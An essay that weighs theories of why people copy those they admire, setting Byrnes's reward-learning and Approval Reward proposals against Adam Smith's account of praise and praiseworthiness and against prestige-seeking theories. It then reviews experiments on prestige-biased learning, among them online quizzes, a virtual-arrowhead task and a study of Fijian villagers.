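Byrnes argues that ordinary reward learning would make an admired person's activities attractive to me only for a while. Suppose that Alice skateboards, and that thinking of her is pleasant because of a primary reward, one that is built into the brain and doesn't depend on a learned expectation, as in Byrnes's example of infatuation. He accepts that skateboarding gains positive valence at first, because thoughts of it often come just before thoughts of Alice. But when I think of myself skateboarding, no primary reward follows, and my brain keeps adjusting its concepts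 and estimates until they match the rewards that actually arrive. I end up finding the thought of Alice skateboarding attractive and the thought of myself skateboarding neutral.

Byrnes gives no numbers, but Schultner and colleagues' learning rule can illustrate the argument. Suppose the value of a thought is the sum of the weights of its parts, and the possible parts are Alice, me and skateboarding. All three weights start at 0, and thinking of Alice skateboarding brings a reward of 1. Alice and skateboarding share the credit, so each reaches a weight of 0.5. The first time I imagine myself skateboarding, the thought has a value of 0.5, all from skateboarding, and I am tempted to try, which is Path 1. But no reward comes. If I go on having both thoughts, the weights settle at 2/3 for Alice, 1/3 for skateboarding and −1/3 for me. The thought of Alice skateboarding is still worth 1, but the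 thought of myself skateboarding is worth 0, so I am no longer tempted to try. Skateboarding keeps some of its appeal, so I may still enjoy watching a stranger do it.

In June 2026 Byrnes disowned most of the post that proposed Path 1, and told readers they probably shouldn't bother with it. One problem he gave was that parts of the post dealt with learned guesses about valence. He now thinks that when one person thinks about another, a built-in reward is almost always present and overrides the guess. This change affects his broader account of admiration, but the argument about skateboarding doesn't depend on it.

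### Which copied habits would last

The retraction depends on the learner getting no reward when she does X herself. Byrnes does not distinguish between kinds of copying here, but his argument seems to apply much more strongly to tastes than to skills that reward the learner directly.

Steaming planks is such a skill. Suppose the apprentice first tries it only because she admires the builder and everything he does looks good to her. If her planks bend well, the thought "me steaming a plank" is now rewarded in its own right, and its value will settle at whatever steaming is worth to her. The appeal that came from admiring him only has to last until she has tried it. After that, she would keep steaming even if she came to dislike him.

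The timing could be a problem, because a hull takes months to build and the borrowed appeal may fade before the boat is launched. A plank that lies flush is a smaller, earlier reward, which may help. In the same month as his retraction, Byrnes wrote that a person who wants to do something must either have a continuing history of primary reward right after doing it, or be doing it for the sake of something else she consciously has in mind, like someone who goes upstairs to get a sweater. An apprentice who steams planks while thinking of a dry boat has the second kind of motivation.

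*Social status part 2/2* contains a good example of copying for this reason, though Byrnes presents it as an example of letting someone else lead. A tourist in a dangerous country follows her guide's wishes because the guide knows more than she does. If the guide wants to stay away from a river, it may be full of piranhas. The tourist doesn't have to admire the guide, and she may stop deferring when the guide starts making racist jokes. This kind of deference requires only that the tourist wants to survive, so the retraction doesn't affect it.

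A taste is different. Suppose the builder always wears a faded blue cap, and the apprentice buys one like it, though it keeps off rain no better than her old hat. If Byrnes is right, she should go on liking the sight of his cap but lose interest in her own. Yet people sometimes keep the tastes of those they admire for years. A wish for approval could explain this, and is the obvious alternative to ordinary reward learning. But a taste can also become enjoyable in itself, as when skateboarding turns out to be fun. Or wearing the cap might remind her of the builder, which she enjoys. If so, hanging his old cap on a nail should please her just as much as wearing one.

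Rare decisions might escape the correction too. An apprentice who takes up boatbuilding because she admires a boatbuilder chooses her trade only once, so she can't learn from repeated trials that the choice brings no reward. But she can imagine life as a boatbuilder many times before she chooses, and on Byrnes's account each unrewarded daydream should make the trade less appealing.

Under value shaping, she raises her own estimate of the cap's value every time she sees the builder choose his, and she never learns to separate "him wearing it" from "me wearing it". Using the rates from the plank example, suppose that she sees him in his cap once between each of her own wearings, and that wearing hers always brings a result of 0. The cap's value settles into a cycle between about 0.23 and 0.38 for as long as he keeps wearing his. If he moves away, it falls to about 0.03 after she wears hers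 five more times. Value shaping would therefore maintain a useless habit while the builder was around, whereas Byrnes's argument implies that the habit should fade even in his company. Najar and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these predictions, because the symbols there always won or lost points for the player who chose them.

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which children aged three to five earned a plastic disc for each correct answer on a task. The disc did not improve their performance, so they seem not to have cared about it. They then watched other children receive the same kind of disc, and on a later task, getting the disc did improve their performance. The paper's interpretation is that the children inferred that their peers wanted the disc and came to want it too.

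This suggests that a want can spread to someone who has gained nothing from it so far, although the children may have hoped that the disc would be useful for something. It doesn't refute Byrnes, who accepts that a borrowed attraction can work for a time. To test his retraction, researchers would have to keep giving children discs for weeks and see whether the children still worked for them after the discs had proved useless.

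## The view that people copy those whose approval they want

If the apprentice wants the builder to think well of her, she has a reason to go on wearing a useless blue cap like his. Adam Smith connected admiration with this kind of wish in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759. He wrote that admiring other people's character and conduct disposes us to want to be as admirable as they are, and to want others to feel the same way about us. He called the desire to excel "emulation" and thought it began in admiration of other people's excellence.

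Smith wrote that admiration "necessarily" makes us want to be admired ourselves, so on his account the apprentice could hardly admire the builder without some wish to be admired herself. But he distinguished the love of praise, which is a desire for other people's good opinion, from the love of praiseworthiness, which is a desire to deserve that opinion whether or not anyone holds it. He thought that the two often blend but that neither is simply a form of the other.

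### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it lead to different reactions when the praise is undeserved. Suppose the village praises the apprentice for a hull that her cousin built. If she wants only praise, she should be delighted. Smith grants that vain people enjoy such praise, but thinks most people get little pleasure from it, because a man who applauds us for something we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person".

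If she refuses to sell a hull with a hidden flaw and nobody ever finds out, Smith still expects her to feel satisfaction. He thinks she imagines how people would regard her if they knew the facts, and enjoys the approval they would give. He points out that people have given up their lives for fame they could not live to enjoy. If approval that will come only after death can move someone that strongly, he argues, so can approval that would come only if the truth were known.

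Smith also explains why people would need both wishes. Someone who wanted only approval would try to seem fit for society by faking virtues and hiding vices. To be fit for it, he must also want to be "what he himself approves of in other men". This second wish makes what he admires in others a standard for himself. If the apprentice admires the builder for being scrupulous about hidden flaws, she will fall short of her own standard unless she is scrupulous too. That gives her a reason to be scrupulous even if nobody notices.

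It doesn't make her indifferent to other people, though. In the preceding chapter, Smith imagines someone who grew up entirely alone, and says that such a person could no more judge his own character than his own face. Other people's reactions are the mirror in which we first see ourselves. Later we can consult an imagined "impartial spectator", who knows what we did and has no stake in it, and who can overrule the neighbours. But every judgment we make of ourselves refers to what other people think, would think under some condition, or ought to think. An apprentice who had never paid attention to anyone's approval or disapproval could not have learned to judge herself.

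Actual praise also matters more to people who are less sure of their own merit. Smith reports that Racine was so disgusted by the cool reception of his *Phaedra* that he resolved to write no more for the stage, while the two greatest mathematicians Smith had known never seemed uneasy when the public ignored their work. Mathematicians can check their proofs, whereas a young poet has to rely on readers to learn whether a poem is beautiful. By the same reasoning, the apprentice should care less about praise for her hull than about praise for her manners, because she can check for herself whether the hull leaks.

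Praise would then be partly a source of information, but Smith argues that people also want it for its own sake. A man who went to court only to learn whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges. Similarly, people who wanted praise only to learn whether they deserved it would not seek it by unfair means, yet even people well above average have done so.

### A reward for other people's good feelings

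Smith wrote that nature taught people to feel pleasure when others regard them favourably, but he did not try to explain how a brain might produce it. Byrnes proposed a mechanism, Approval Reward, in November 2025. He thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of built-in rewards, including Approval Reward and the reward for eating when hungry. Approval Reward makes me feel good when a person who matters to me seems to have good feelings about me, what I am doing or something connected with me. It makes me feel bad when those feelings seem bad.

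A built-in reward of this kind is hard to design. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks I'm stupid. My ideas of Rita, politics and implied insults are patterns of nerve activity that my brain formed during my lifetime, so my genes could not have specified in advance which patterns should hurt. Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, calls this a symbol grounding problem, meaning that something has to connect learned concepts to innate reactions.

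Byrnes answers that when I see a man get punched in the stomach, the thought overlaps with the thought of a punch in my own stomach, so I wince slightly. The hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates innate drives, contain no concept of a stranger's stomach, but they can react to the wince. Similarly, when the apprentice sees the builder smile at her plank, her brain produces a faint copy of his pleasure. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is involuntary and takes a fraction of a second. It doesn't require kindness, since a faint copy of a rival's pain can feel good.

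Approval Reward also requires the echo of the builder's pleasure to come while he is thinking about her. Byrnes derives this drive from the same circuit as compassion in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 essay that he has since turned into a preprint. Compassion amounts to wanting other people to feel pleasure, and Approval Reward amounts to wanting them to feel pleasure when they think about you. One circuit can produce both because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is very often thinking about you.

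Approval from friends and idols is the most rewarding because the strength of the reward depends on whether a person's brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that rises when an encounter seems important. The apprentice finds the builder's approval very rewarding because she thinks he is on her side and her heart beats faster when he comes over. A friendly stranger on a ferry leaves her calm, so his approval means little to her.

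Byrnes once thought the reward depended on how much someone likes or admires the other person, but in May 2025 he decided that it depended on how important the other person seems. This weakens the link with admiration. The apprentice might also crave praise from a harbour master who has never built anything but controls the moorings, as long as she doesn't see him as an enemy. Byrnes uses the same idea to help explain why powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies. They choose flatterers, but their importance also makes the people around them unusually eager to please.

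### Imagined approval, pride and self-image

If the apprentice merely pictures the builder nodding at the plank, she gets a much weaker version of the reward she would get from impressing him in person. She can do this at any moment, and Byrnes thinks most people get into the habit of doing it all day long. He would not be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, though that figure is a guess.

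Byrnes gives an example from his own life. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, which he considers a waste of time. He now thinks that as he rereads each paragraph, he is imagining that person reading and liking it. The imagined reader is so far in the background of his mind that he did not notice this for years. He equates the pleasure of such moments with pride.

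Imagined approval can also affect which desires people regard as their own. Suppose I like both reading in bed and walking alone. If my friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms, I will probably think of walking as something I truly want and reading as a bad habit I fail to resist. If they admire the well-read, I will probably think the reverse. According to Byrnes, when I think about myself, rather than the book or the path, I tend to see myself as others would, so their likely reaction affects how the thought feels. The desires that look good from their point of view are the ones I use willpower to pursue and would keep if I could redesign myself.

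This resembles Smith's account of imagined applause, except that Smith's spectator is impartial and well informed, while Byrnes's audience consists of particular people whom the learner may misjudge. Byrnes thinks people can upend their lives because they feel their idols would be impressed, even when those idols would not be. An apprentice who relied on such an audience could learn scruples from a scrupulous builder, but she would learn to cheat from a cheat she admired. If she imagined Smith's spectator instead, she could at least ask whether the cheat deserved her admiration.

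They also differ on whether wanting to deserve praise is a separate wish. Approval Reward can account for some of Smith's cases without one. The apprentice might take little pleasure in praise for her cousin's hull because she can't help picturing the villagers' contempt if they found out. Smith would reply that she is ashamed of deserving their contempt, and that she pictures it because of that shame. It would be hard to tell which explanation is right by asking her.

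### Path 2

Byrnes's Path 2 requires me to want Alice's approval, unlike Path 1, which he withdrew. Alice likes skateboarding, so she will like or admire me more if I skateboard, and I try it for that reason. I don't have to reason this out, because the idea of myself on a skateboard may just come with a pleasant sense of Alice watching.

The objection that led Byrnes to give up Path 1 does not apply to Path 2, because thinking of myself skateboarding now does bring a small built-in reward. In the earlier invented example, the value of that thought settled at 0. If picturing her approval is worth 0.3, the value will settle at 0.3 and stay there as long as picturing her approval remains that pleasant, so even a useless blue cap could keep its appeal for years.

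Path 2 also differs in predicting that people copy what the exemplar approves of, which is usually, but not always, what he does. Suppose the builder smokes a pipe and tells every apprentice that he wishes he had never started. An apprentice who is attracted to whatever he does will want a pipe, but one who wants his approval will avoid pipes. And if he can't stand people who dress like him, the apprentice who wants his approval should stop wearing the cap as soon as she finds out.

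Byrnes gives the example of 13-year-olds, who tend to find 40-year-olds embarrassing and irrelevant, and 17-year-olds awesome and important. So they copy the norms of 17-year-olds, and ignore those of 40-year-olds or make a show of breaking them. The example is familiar, though he cites no data for it. It counts against the idea that children simply seek approval where it benefits them, since the 40-year-olds control the money and the car. It counts less clearly against Henrich and Gil-White, because a 13-year-old will soon have to manage life at 17, and may reasonably judge that 17-year-olds know more about it than her parents do.

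The theory is more vulnerable about who can be in the audience. Byrnes argues that people who think they are rejecting all norms to be themselves are almost certainly following norms from somewhere else, perhaps those of film characters or historical figures. Their friends might also admire uniqueness itself. This may be true, but if the audience can include dead or fictional people, an observer can explain nearly any habit by finding someone who would have liked it. To test the theory, researchers would need to establish whose approval a person cares about before seeing what she copies.

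Path 2 also requires someone to like X in the first place. If the apprentice wears a blue cap for the builder's approval, and the builder wears his for his own teacher's approval, somebody at the start of the chain must have liked blue caps for another reason. That reason could be an ordinary reward, such as keeping the sun off. Byrnes accepts that people may then come to care deeply about something only because others do, and the theory doesn't predict what it will be.

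### Whether prestige is the real aim

Byrnes describes a much stronger claim, which he associates with Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who wrote together about hidden motives. As he summarises it, people generally act to maximise their future prestige, and this explains a large share of human behaviour. If they don't feel this motive, that is because deceiving themselves about it also helps them win prestige. On this view, the apprentice who refuses to sell a flawed hull is seeking prestige, and her sincere denial helps her gain it.

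Smith knew an older version of this claim. He complained that "splenetic philosophers" attributed to vanity every action that really came from the love of praiseworthiness, as peevish people do when they judge their neighbours. He conceded that the two motives can mix, and that a person may not know how much each influenced her.

Byrnes agrees that people seek prestige and that it is sometimes a very important motive. But he thinks one built-in reward leads people to seek prestige, to claim credit and avoid blame, and to follow norms, and that none of these is secretly a means to another. Suppose I bring Zoe good news. If prestige is always the aim, I enjoy telling her because she will think more highly of me afterwards. Byrnes thinks I enjoy it because she is pleased with me now, and any gain in my standing is incidental.

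In November 2025 he called this a minor dispute, because both theories predict more or less the same behaviour. But their predictions may sometimes differ. Suppose I visit Zoe in hospital, and a sedative will wipe out her memory of the afternoon. I can't gain lasting credit with her, but her pleasure while I'm there could be as rewarding as ever. Even then, a believer in the prestige theory could say that I was acting from a habit that usually earns credit.

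By 2026 Byrnes was arguing that what makes people proud often differs from what will raise their status. People sometimes stand up for a principle although they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Others care how a cartoon character would judge them, though it can't raise their standing. These cases count against the simplest form of the prestige theory. A defender could answer that the dissenter hopes for vindication later, or for the respect of a few people who agree with her. That answer stretches the idea of prestige to cover any audience at any time, but Byrnes can't easily object to this because his own theory relies on equally flexible audiences.

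He also doubts that evolution could make status a built-in goal, because status is an abstract idea that each person has to learn. A reward triggered by an echo of someone else's pleasure is simpler and easier for genes to build, and it would produce status-seeking as one of its effects. He rejects evolved self-deception on similar grounds. A programmer who writes the training code for an image classifier, but does not choose its pictures, can't edit the code to make the classifier confused about the tyres of one particular car. In the same way, Byrnes thinks, no genetic change could make people ignorant of one particular motive. He does accept that people engage in ordinary wishful thinking. If he is right, someone who says she isn't trying to impress anyone is more believable than the prestige theory implies, though she could still be mistaken.

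### How one drive can produce two wishes

Approval Reward does not distinguish between wanting one person's approval and wanting wide esteem. The difference lies in who matters to the learner, as a rough formula can show. Byrnes gives no equation, but he describes arousal as multiplying the strength of the reward, so suppose that one person's good opinion is worth

F × A

where F is how far the learner sees that person as a friend and A is how much arousal the person causes. With invented numbers, the builder has an F of 1 and an A of 0.9, so his approval is worth 0.9. Each of 30 villagers has an F of 0.5 and an A of 0.04, which makes one villager's approval worth 0.02 and the approval of all 30 worth 0.6. If the apprentice had to choose, she would please the builder and let the village think what it liked.

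Then she marries into a large local family, and the villagers begin to matter to her. If each one's A rises to 0.1, their combined approval is worth 1.5, and she now has reason to seek it even if the builder thinks somewhat less of her as a result. Her drive has not changed, but she has become something of a prestige-seeker because more people matter to her.

On Byrnes's account, a learner could lack prestige-seeking and still copy the people she admires, because she needs only one or two people whose approval she values. She might keep copying the builder after his death, since she can still imagine his approval. But if she didn't seek approval at all, she could not copy by Path 2. She could still learn to steam planks, but the cap would not appeal to her, and she would need some other reason to adopt his scruple about hidden flaws.

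Wanting someone's approval doesn't have to involve wanting more esteem than others have. The formula contains no comparison with other people, so the apprentice should be just as happy if the builder admires six other apprentices equally. But Byrnes suggested in his earlier work that people might get used to admiration, so that only more than the usual amount feels good. An apprentice who got used to it would need more and more approval to get the same pleasure, and she might look for it elsewhere once the builder had no more to give. If Byrnes is right, approval-seeking could turn into prestige-seeking without any new drive.

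### Evidence that the drive exists

Byrnes gives several reasons to think the wish for approval is innate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, where he still calls it the "drive to feel liked / admired", he writes that children crave admiration remarkably early, even when it brings them nothing else, and that adults do too. He would be much happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do far more for his goals. He also thinks the wish exists in every culture but varies greatly in strength between people, as hunger and sensitivity to pain do. Learned tricks vary less, in his view, because nearly everyone discovers them, as with using fingernails for scratching.

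These are mostly appeals to common experience, and reward learning could explain some of them. A person who has found since infancy that approval from important people leads to good things may apply that lesson to Tom Hanks, much as participants in Schultner and colleagues' experiments applied their trust in majorities to a new task. Byrnes would probably answer that a learned taste for approval should fade wherever approval brings nothing. But in everyday life approval keeps bringing help and company, so the taste would rarely fade. If people learn to want approval, the third explanation of copying becomes a special case of the second, and a learner with an unusual upbringing might not want it.

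The proposed brain circuit is speculative, as Byrnes acknowledges, and the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. He argues that rodent studies clearly show that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can organise innate social reactions. But as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would class people as friends or enemies. He guesses that they are among hundreds of small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus, and models them on two known groups that control hunger and fullness by suppressing each other. Rodents may not want admiration at all, and there is almost no data on the human hypothalamus at this level of detail.

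Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths lack the drive, which would make them a useful test. He relies on the psychologist Martha Stout, who wrote that the best warning sign of a sociopath is a frequent appeal for pity. He reasons that most people dislike being pitied because it is so far from being admired, whereas someone with little or no Approval Reward can appeal for pity freely. He adds that the two high-functioning sociopaths he thinks he has known both did this a lot.

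This evidence is anecdotal. Stout drew on what her patients told her about people who had harmed them, and those patients would remember the appeals for pity that worked. Byrnes traces sociopathy to low arousal, which on his theory would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval. Even a careful study might therefore not show which of the two caused a difference between sociopaths and other people. The anecdotes are also about manipulation, not copying, so they don't show whether sociopaths pick up fewer of the tastes and scruples of those around them.

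## Do people copy the prestigious when nobody is watching?

Researchers can learn something about people's motives from what they copy when copying brings them no credit. If the apprentice copies the builder only to win his approval, she should copy him less in a locked shed that he will never enter. But she should copy him just as much there if she only wants a dry boat, because a steamed plank bends the same way whether or not he sees it. A learner who keeps copying in private doesn't need a real audience, though she may still have an imagined one. Under Byrnes's theory, for example, the apprentice could be imagining the builder's approval.

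Three experiments on adults come close to this situation, though they were designed to find out whether people treat other people's attention as a guide to who knows best. Whether they also test private copying depends on what participants could see of one another and what earned them money.

### A quiz that kept copying private

The online quiz in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing this. It began with 269 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, and 225 finished. They played live in 30 groups of up to ten. Each player had 15 seconds to answer each of 100 two-choice questions on geography, art history, languages and which of two things was heavier. Instead of answering, a player could press "Ask Someone Else" and pick a group member who had answered, scoring a point if that person was right. Nobody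 found out during the quiz which answers were correct.

Each group played in one of three conditions, which differed in what players could see when they chose whom to copy.

| Condition | First 40 questions | Last 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Random ID numbers | A choice of ID numbers or times copied |
| Prestige | Scores so far | A choice of ID numbers or times copied |
| Success | Scores so far | A choice of earlier scores or times copied |

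"Times copied" was the number of times other players had used someone's answers in the first 40 questions. In the prestige condition, those players had seen scores, so the count was an indirect sign of knowledge. It did not indicate knowledge in the control condition, where players had chosen among random numbers.

Players who looked at scores in the first round copied the top scorer an estimated 94% of the time. In the second round, those who looked at how many times each player had been copied chose the most-copied player 98% of the time. The researchers also estimated which information players preferred to see, on a scale where zero means no preference and positive numbers favour times copied. The estimate was 3.15 in the prestige condition, with an 89% credible interval (the range with an 89% probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model) from 1.32 to 5.09. In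 the success condition it was −3.62 (−5.47 to −1.81), so players clearly preferred scores when they could get them.

Brand and colleagues conclude that people use prestige when it is informative and scores are unavailable. The evidence that they ignore it when it is uninformative is weaker. In the control condition, the estimate was 1.57 (−0.22 to 3.45), so players may have favoured the meaningless counts, possibly strongly. How often players copied is better evidence that they noticed the difference. In the last 60 questions, they copied 9% of the time in the control condition, 13.5% in the prestige condition and 15% in the success condition.

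Judging by the rules, copying was private. Players could see how often each person had been copied, but not by whom. These counts covered only the first 40 questions, so copying on the last 60 did not affect any number that others would see. The people copied were strangers identified by random three-digit IDs, and Brand and colleagues describe no message telling players when they had been copied.

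Players weren't paid for being copied either. Everyone received $10, and the 16 people who scored over 85% received another $20. A player who wanted others to copy her even had a reason not to copy them, because they could use her answer only if she had given one of her own. Players may not have thought this through, but a prestige-seeker had no reason under these rules to copy more often than anyone else.

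So some people copied those whom others had copied, although it could bring them neither thanks nor a following. They did not copy very often, though. Of the 225 who finished, 68 never copied anyone, and only 19 copied on more than half the questions. An earlier version of the quiz suggests a reason other than the missing audience. Its players copied surprisingly little, and their written comments suggested that the word "copy" reminded them of cheating in tests, so the researchers relabelled the button. Those players may have worried about what the researchers, who could see the data, would think of them, or about how they saw themselves. Either way, a sense of how copying looks seems to have made people copy less, even in an anonymous quiz.

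The evidence that copying made players more accurate is mixed. Average scores were 69.7% in the prestige condition, 69.5% in the success condition and 66.9% in the control condition, but these differences were too uncertain to show that the conditions affected accuracy. In the two conditions where scores had been visible, however, people who copied more also scored higher. Players concentrated their copying on particular people mainly in groups where someone could see scores. In 16 of these 20 groups, the most-copied player was copied more than ten times, compared with 2 of the 10 control groups. The three best players in the experiment were all in control groups, where others copied them only two, three and five times.

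Brand and colleagues also ran a version in Finland, in which players guessed a hidden pattern on a grid. Players relied least on how often others had been copied when they could see scores for free. When scores cost something to see, they relied on this information as much as when they had nothing else to go on. A person who wants to be right would behave this way, since a rough guide becomes more attractive when a better one is expensive. It is harder to see why the price of a score would affect a wish for someone's approval.

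### Prestige earned in another subject

A learner who wants correct answers should care what a person is admired for. The apprentice has good reason to follow the builder on planks but less reason to follow him on marriage, though she might follow him on both if she mainly wants him to like her. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) used the same kind of quiz to test how much the source of prestige matters.

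The experiment began with 397 people, 332 of whom finished, and the pay was the same as before. For the first 60 questions, players who wanted to copy saw one another's scores on the current topic. For the last 40, they chose between two kinds of information. Their condition determined which two they were offered, out of four: how often others had copied a player on the current topic, on a different topic, or across all topics, and a random ID number.

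Players strongly preferred prestige from the current topic. They chose it over prestige from a different topic about 95% of the time and over prestige from all topics about 94% of the time (percentages here are converted from the published estimates). When they couldn't see prestige from the current topic, they chose prestige from all topics over prestige from a different topic about 92% of the time. They also chose prestige from a different topic over a random ID about 89% of the time.

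Players copied less when the available information was poor. The rates were 18% and 20% in the two conditions that offered prestige from the current topic, and 14% in the one that offered the overall count and the count from another topic. The rate fell to 7% when the choice was between prestige from another topic and a random ID. Only the 7% rate differed clearly from the others. The counts again came from the first round, so nothing a player did in the second round could affect what others saw.

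The players' preference was sensible, though not always the best one. First-round art scores had a correlation of 0.71 with second-round art scores, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for scores on the other topics. In geography, however, the overall score was a better guide (0.59) than the geography score (0.47). Players couldn't see these correlations. They seem to have already believed that one should ask an expert in the subject, perhaps because of their own experience or advice like the aunt's warning about crowds.

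The experiment does not show that someone who wanted an admired person's approval would be equally choosy, because participants knew the people they could copy only by three-digit numbers and had little reason to want their approval. Brand and colleagues point out that celebrities often influence people on subjects the celebrities know little about, and suggest that this happens partly because followers can't reach or recognise a better expert. Byrnes could instead say that it happens because followers care what the celebrities think.

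Brand and colleagues describe a study of volunteer groups in Cornwall, including chess and rowing clubs. The members already knew one another, so the good opinion of respected members might have mattered to them. When they had to nominate someone to answer a bonus round of a quiz for the group, they chose people with high scores rather than the people the group respected most. But choosing a quiz representative is different from copying what someone does.

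### Attention that carries no information

In the quizzes, prestige was usually some indication of knowledge. Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012), in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, removed that connection. They asked 113 students at the University of Missouri to design virtual arrowheads and use them in three "seasons" of 30 hunts each. A hunt could bring in up to 1,000 calories, depending on how close the arrowhead's length, width, thickness and shape were to a hidden ideal, while its colour made no difference.

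Between hunts, a student could keep the same arrowhead, spend 167 calories to redesign it, or look at someone else's design without spending any calories and copy as much of it as she liked. Before she saw a design's details, a screen showed her the names of four other people and how many seconds each had spent looking at that design. The four people were invented, and their viewing times were random numbers unrelated to the arrowhead's quality.

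Students still tended to choose arrowheads that had received more attention. Each extra second of attention multiplied the odds of choosing an arrowhead over a reference arrowhead by 1.022 to 1.048. Compounded over 13 extra seconds, these effects would raise the odds by 33% to 84%. The effect was statistically significant for two of the four arrowheads and was in the same direction for the other two.

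This experiment is a less convincing test of private copying than the quizzes. A student who saw other people's names beside their viewing times could reasonably assume that those people saw hers. She might also have expected them to interpret a long look as a sign of copying, since students copied at least part of the design after 80% of their looks in the first season and 92% in the third. If she wanted others to see her studying a popular arrowhead, she could have thought they would. But she had little to gain from impressing strangers, and her pay, between $2 and $8, depended only on her own hunting.

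Atkisson and colleagues excluded the 27% of students who said they had not believed that the other people were real. Comparing them with the remaining students might have been useful, because they had nobody to impress. But the comparison would not have settled whether students copy to impress others or to be accurate. Students who thought the other people were invented also had no reason to think the viewing times reflected anyone's judgment, so copying for accuracy should fall as well.

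In the third season, students could see both hunting success and viewing times. A statistical model using only viewing times predicted their choices about as well as one using only success. This is odd if people copy only to do well, because the viewing times were useless. Atkisson and colleagues suggest that students brought a habit of following attention from everyday life. Jiménez and Mesoudi add that the students had spent two seasons with viewing times as their only social information, and may have got used to relying on them.

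There may be a simpler reason why students did not rely more on the success figures. Atkisson and colleagues describe the figures on the screen as belonging to people who had looked at an arrowhead, whereas Jiménez and Mesoudi describe them as the scores of people who had used the arrowheads. If the first description is right, students had to work out for themselves why an onlooker's success would be a reason to choose a design.

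Practice could also have affected the results of the 2020 quiz, though it can't explain all of them. Players in the success condition had chosen by score for 40 questions before they could choose between scores and times copied, so they too preferred the information they were used to. But players in the prestige condition preferred times copied to ID numbers, even though they had never used times copied. There is also no sign that players in the control condition preferred ID numbers, the only information they had practised with.

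### Whom Fijian villagers would ask

Unlike participants in experiments with quizzes and virtual arrowheads, people in a village depend on what they learn. Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people live mainly by fishing and growing crops. Interviewers asked villagers whom they would go to for advice about fishing, growing yams and using plants as medicine. Two years earlier, the team had asked people in two of the villages who was best at these things or knew most about them.

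In those two villages, with about 65 people in the analysis, reputation was by far the best predictor of whom someone would ask. If a villager thought a man was among the best spear fishers, the odds that she would go to him about fishing were 9.9 times higher. The odds were 7.3 times higher for people thought to be the best yam growers and 25 times higher for those thought to know most about medicinal plants.

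Reputation also carried over between subjects, but much more weakly. Being known as a good yam grower multiplied the odds of being asked about fishing by 2.2 and about medicinal plants by 2.5. A reputation for spear fishing multiplied the odds of being asked about yams by 2.4, but did not reliably change the odds of being asked about medicinal plants. This is more carry-over than the 2021 quiz would suggest, but the quiz players always chose between two kinds of information, while the villagers combined everything they knew about a person.

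The interviews took place in private, but a man who is visited for advice knows about the visit, may feel flattered, and may tell his neighbours. A villager who wanted his good opinion would have as much reason to name him as one who wanted to grow bigger yams. Henrich and Broesch stress that the answers do not directly measure whom people learn from. The study therefore gives good evidence about whom villagers consider worth asking, but almost none about what they would copy when nobody is watching.

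The village data are not a clean measure of prestige either. Most of the effects concern how successful villagers think a person is at the activity they want to learn, which is closer to success bias. Henrich and Broesch treat success in other valued activities as prestige, but Jiménez and Mesoudi object that Henrich and Gil-White first described prestige as specific to an activity. Neither measure records how much deference people freely give someone.

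*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* cites the Fijian findings as a sign that people commonly copy those who seem successful rather than those who are. For fishing, at least, the people who seemed successful generally were. The villagers' combined ranking of the best fishers had a correlation of 0.84 with measured fishing efficiency, based on more than 1,700 fish weighed over six years. The researchers had no such measurements for yams or medicinal plants.

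One result does suggest that villagers were looking for knowledge. Education is generally prestigious on the island, yet people were less likely to seek advice from the educated in all three subjects. For fishing, someone with ten years of schooling was about 30 times less likely to be asked than an otherwise similar person with none. Villagers seem to have allowed for the time on the reef that people miss while in school. If they had mainly wanted a connection with esteemed people, they should have asked the educated more often.

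### How much the sceptics' case leaves standing

In 2019, Jiménez and Mesoudi concluded that the evidence gave "mixed support" to the idea that people learn preferentially from the prestigious. Few studies had tested it, and some, including one on children, had found no evidence for it. They also cited a review of the ethnographic record that found little mention of people preferring to copy prestigious individuals, though they noted that earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it.

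Acerbi and Tehrani's study of quotations is one of the negative results. People liked a quotation no better when it was attributed to a famous person, such as Vincent van Gogh, than to an invented one, such as Winston Perkins. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that prestige had no effect because people could easily judge the quotations for themselves and gained nothing by agreeing with anyone. Readers may also have assumed that Winston Perkins was a famous person they had not heard of.

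Verpooten and Dewitte found a different pattern with art. They showed portraits to laypeople and art experts, and told some of them that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Being told this made little difference to laypeople, but experts appreciated the pictures more when they thought the museum owned them. The effect seemed to work through the experts' admiration for the artists.

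These studies concern tastes, which have no right answers to earn points for, so they are more relevant to the wish for approval than the quizzes are. The experts responded as one would expect if people in the art world want to share the tastes of those whose opinions count there. Laypeople have less at stake, and few people care what van Gogh would think of their favourite quotations. But an expert could also take the museum's ownership as a sign that a picture has merits she missed, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

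The quizzes answer part of the 2019 criticism. Jiménez and Mesoudi had called for experiments that vary how well prestige tracks success, and for more comparisons between prestige and direct information about success. Brand and colleagues provided both a year later. In their quiz and in the 2021 quiz, people who consulted a prestige cue nearly always followed it. But later experiments can't fix the weaknesses in the ethnographic evidence, and the quizzes tested only knowledge of facts, so they don't show that people would copy a way of bending planks from someone merely because others had copied him.

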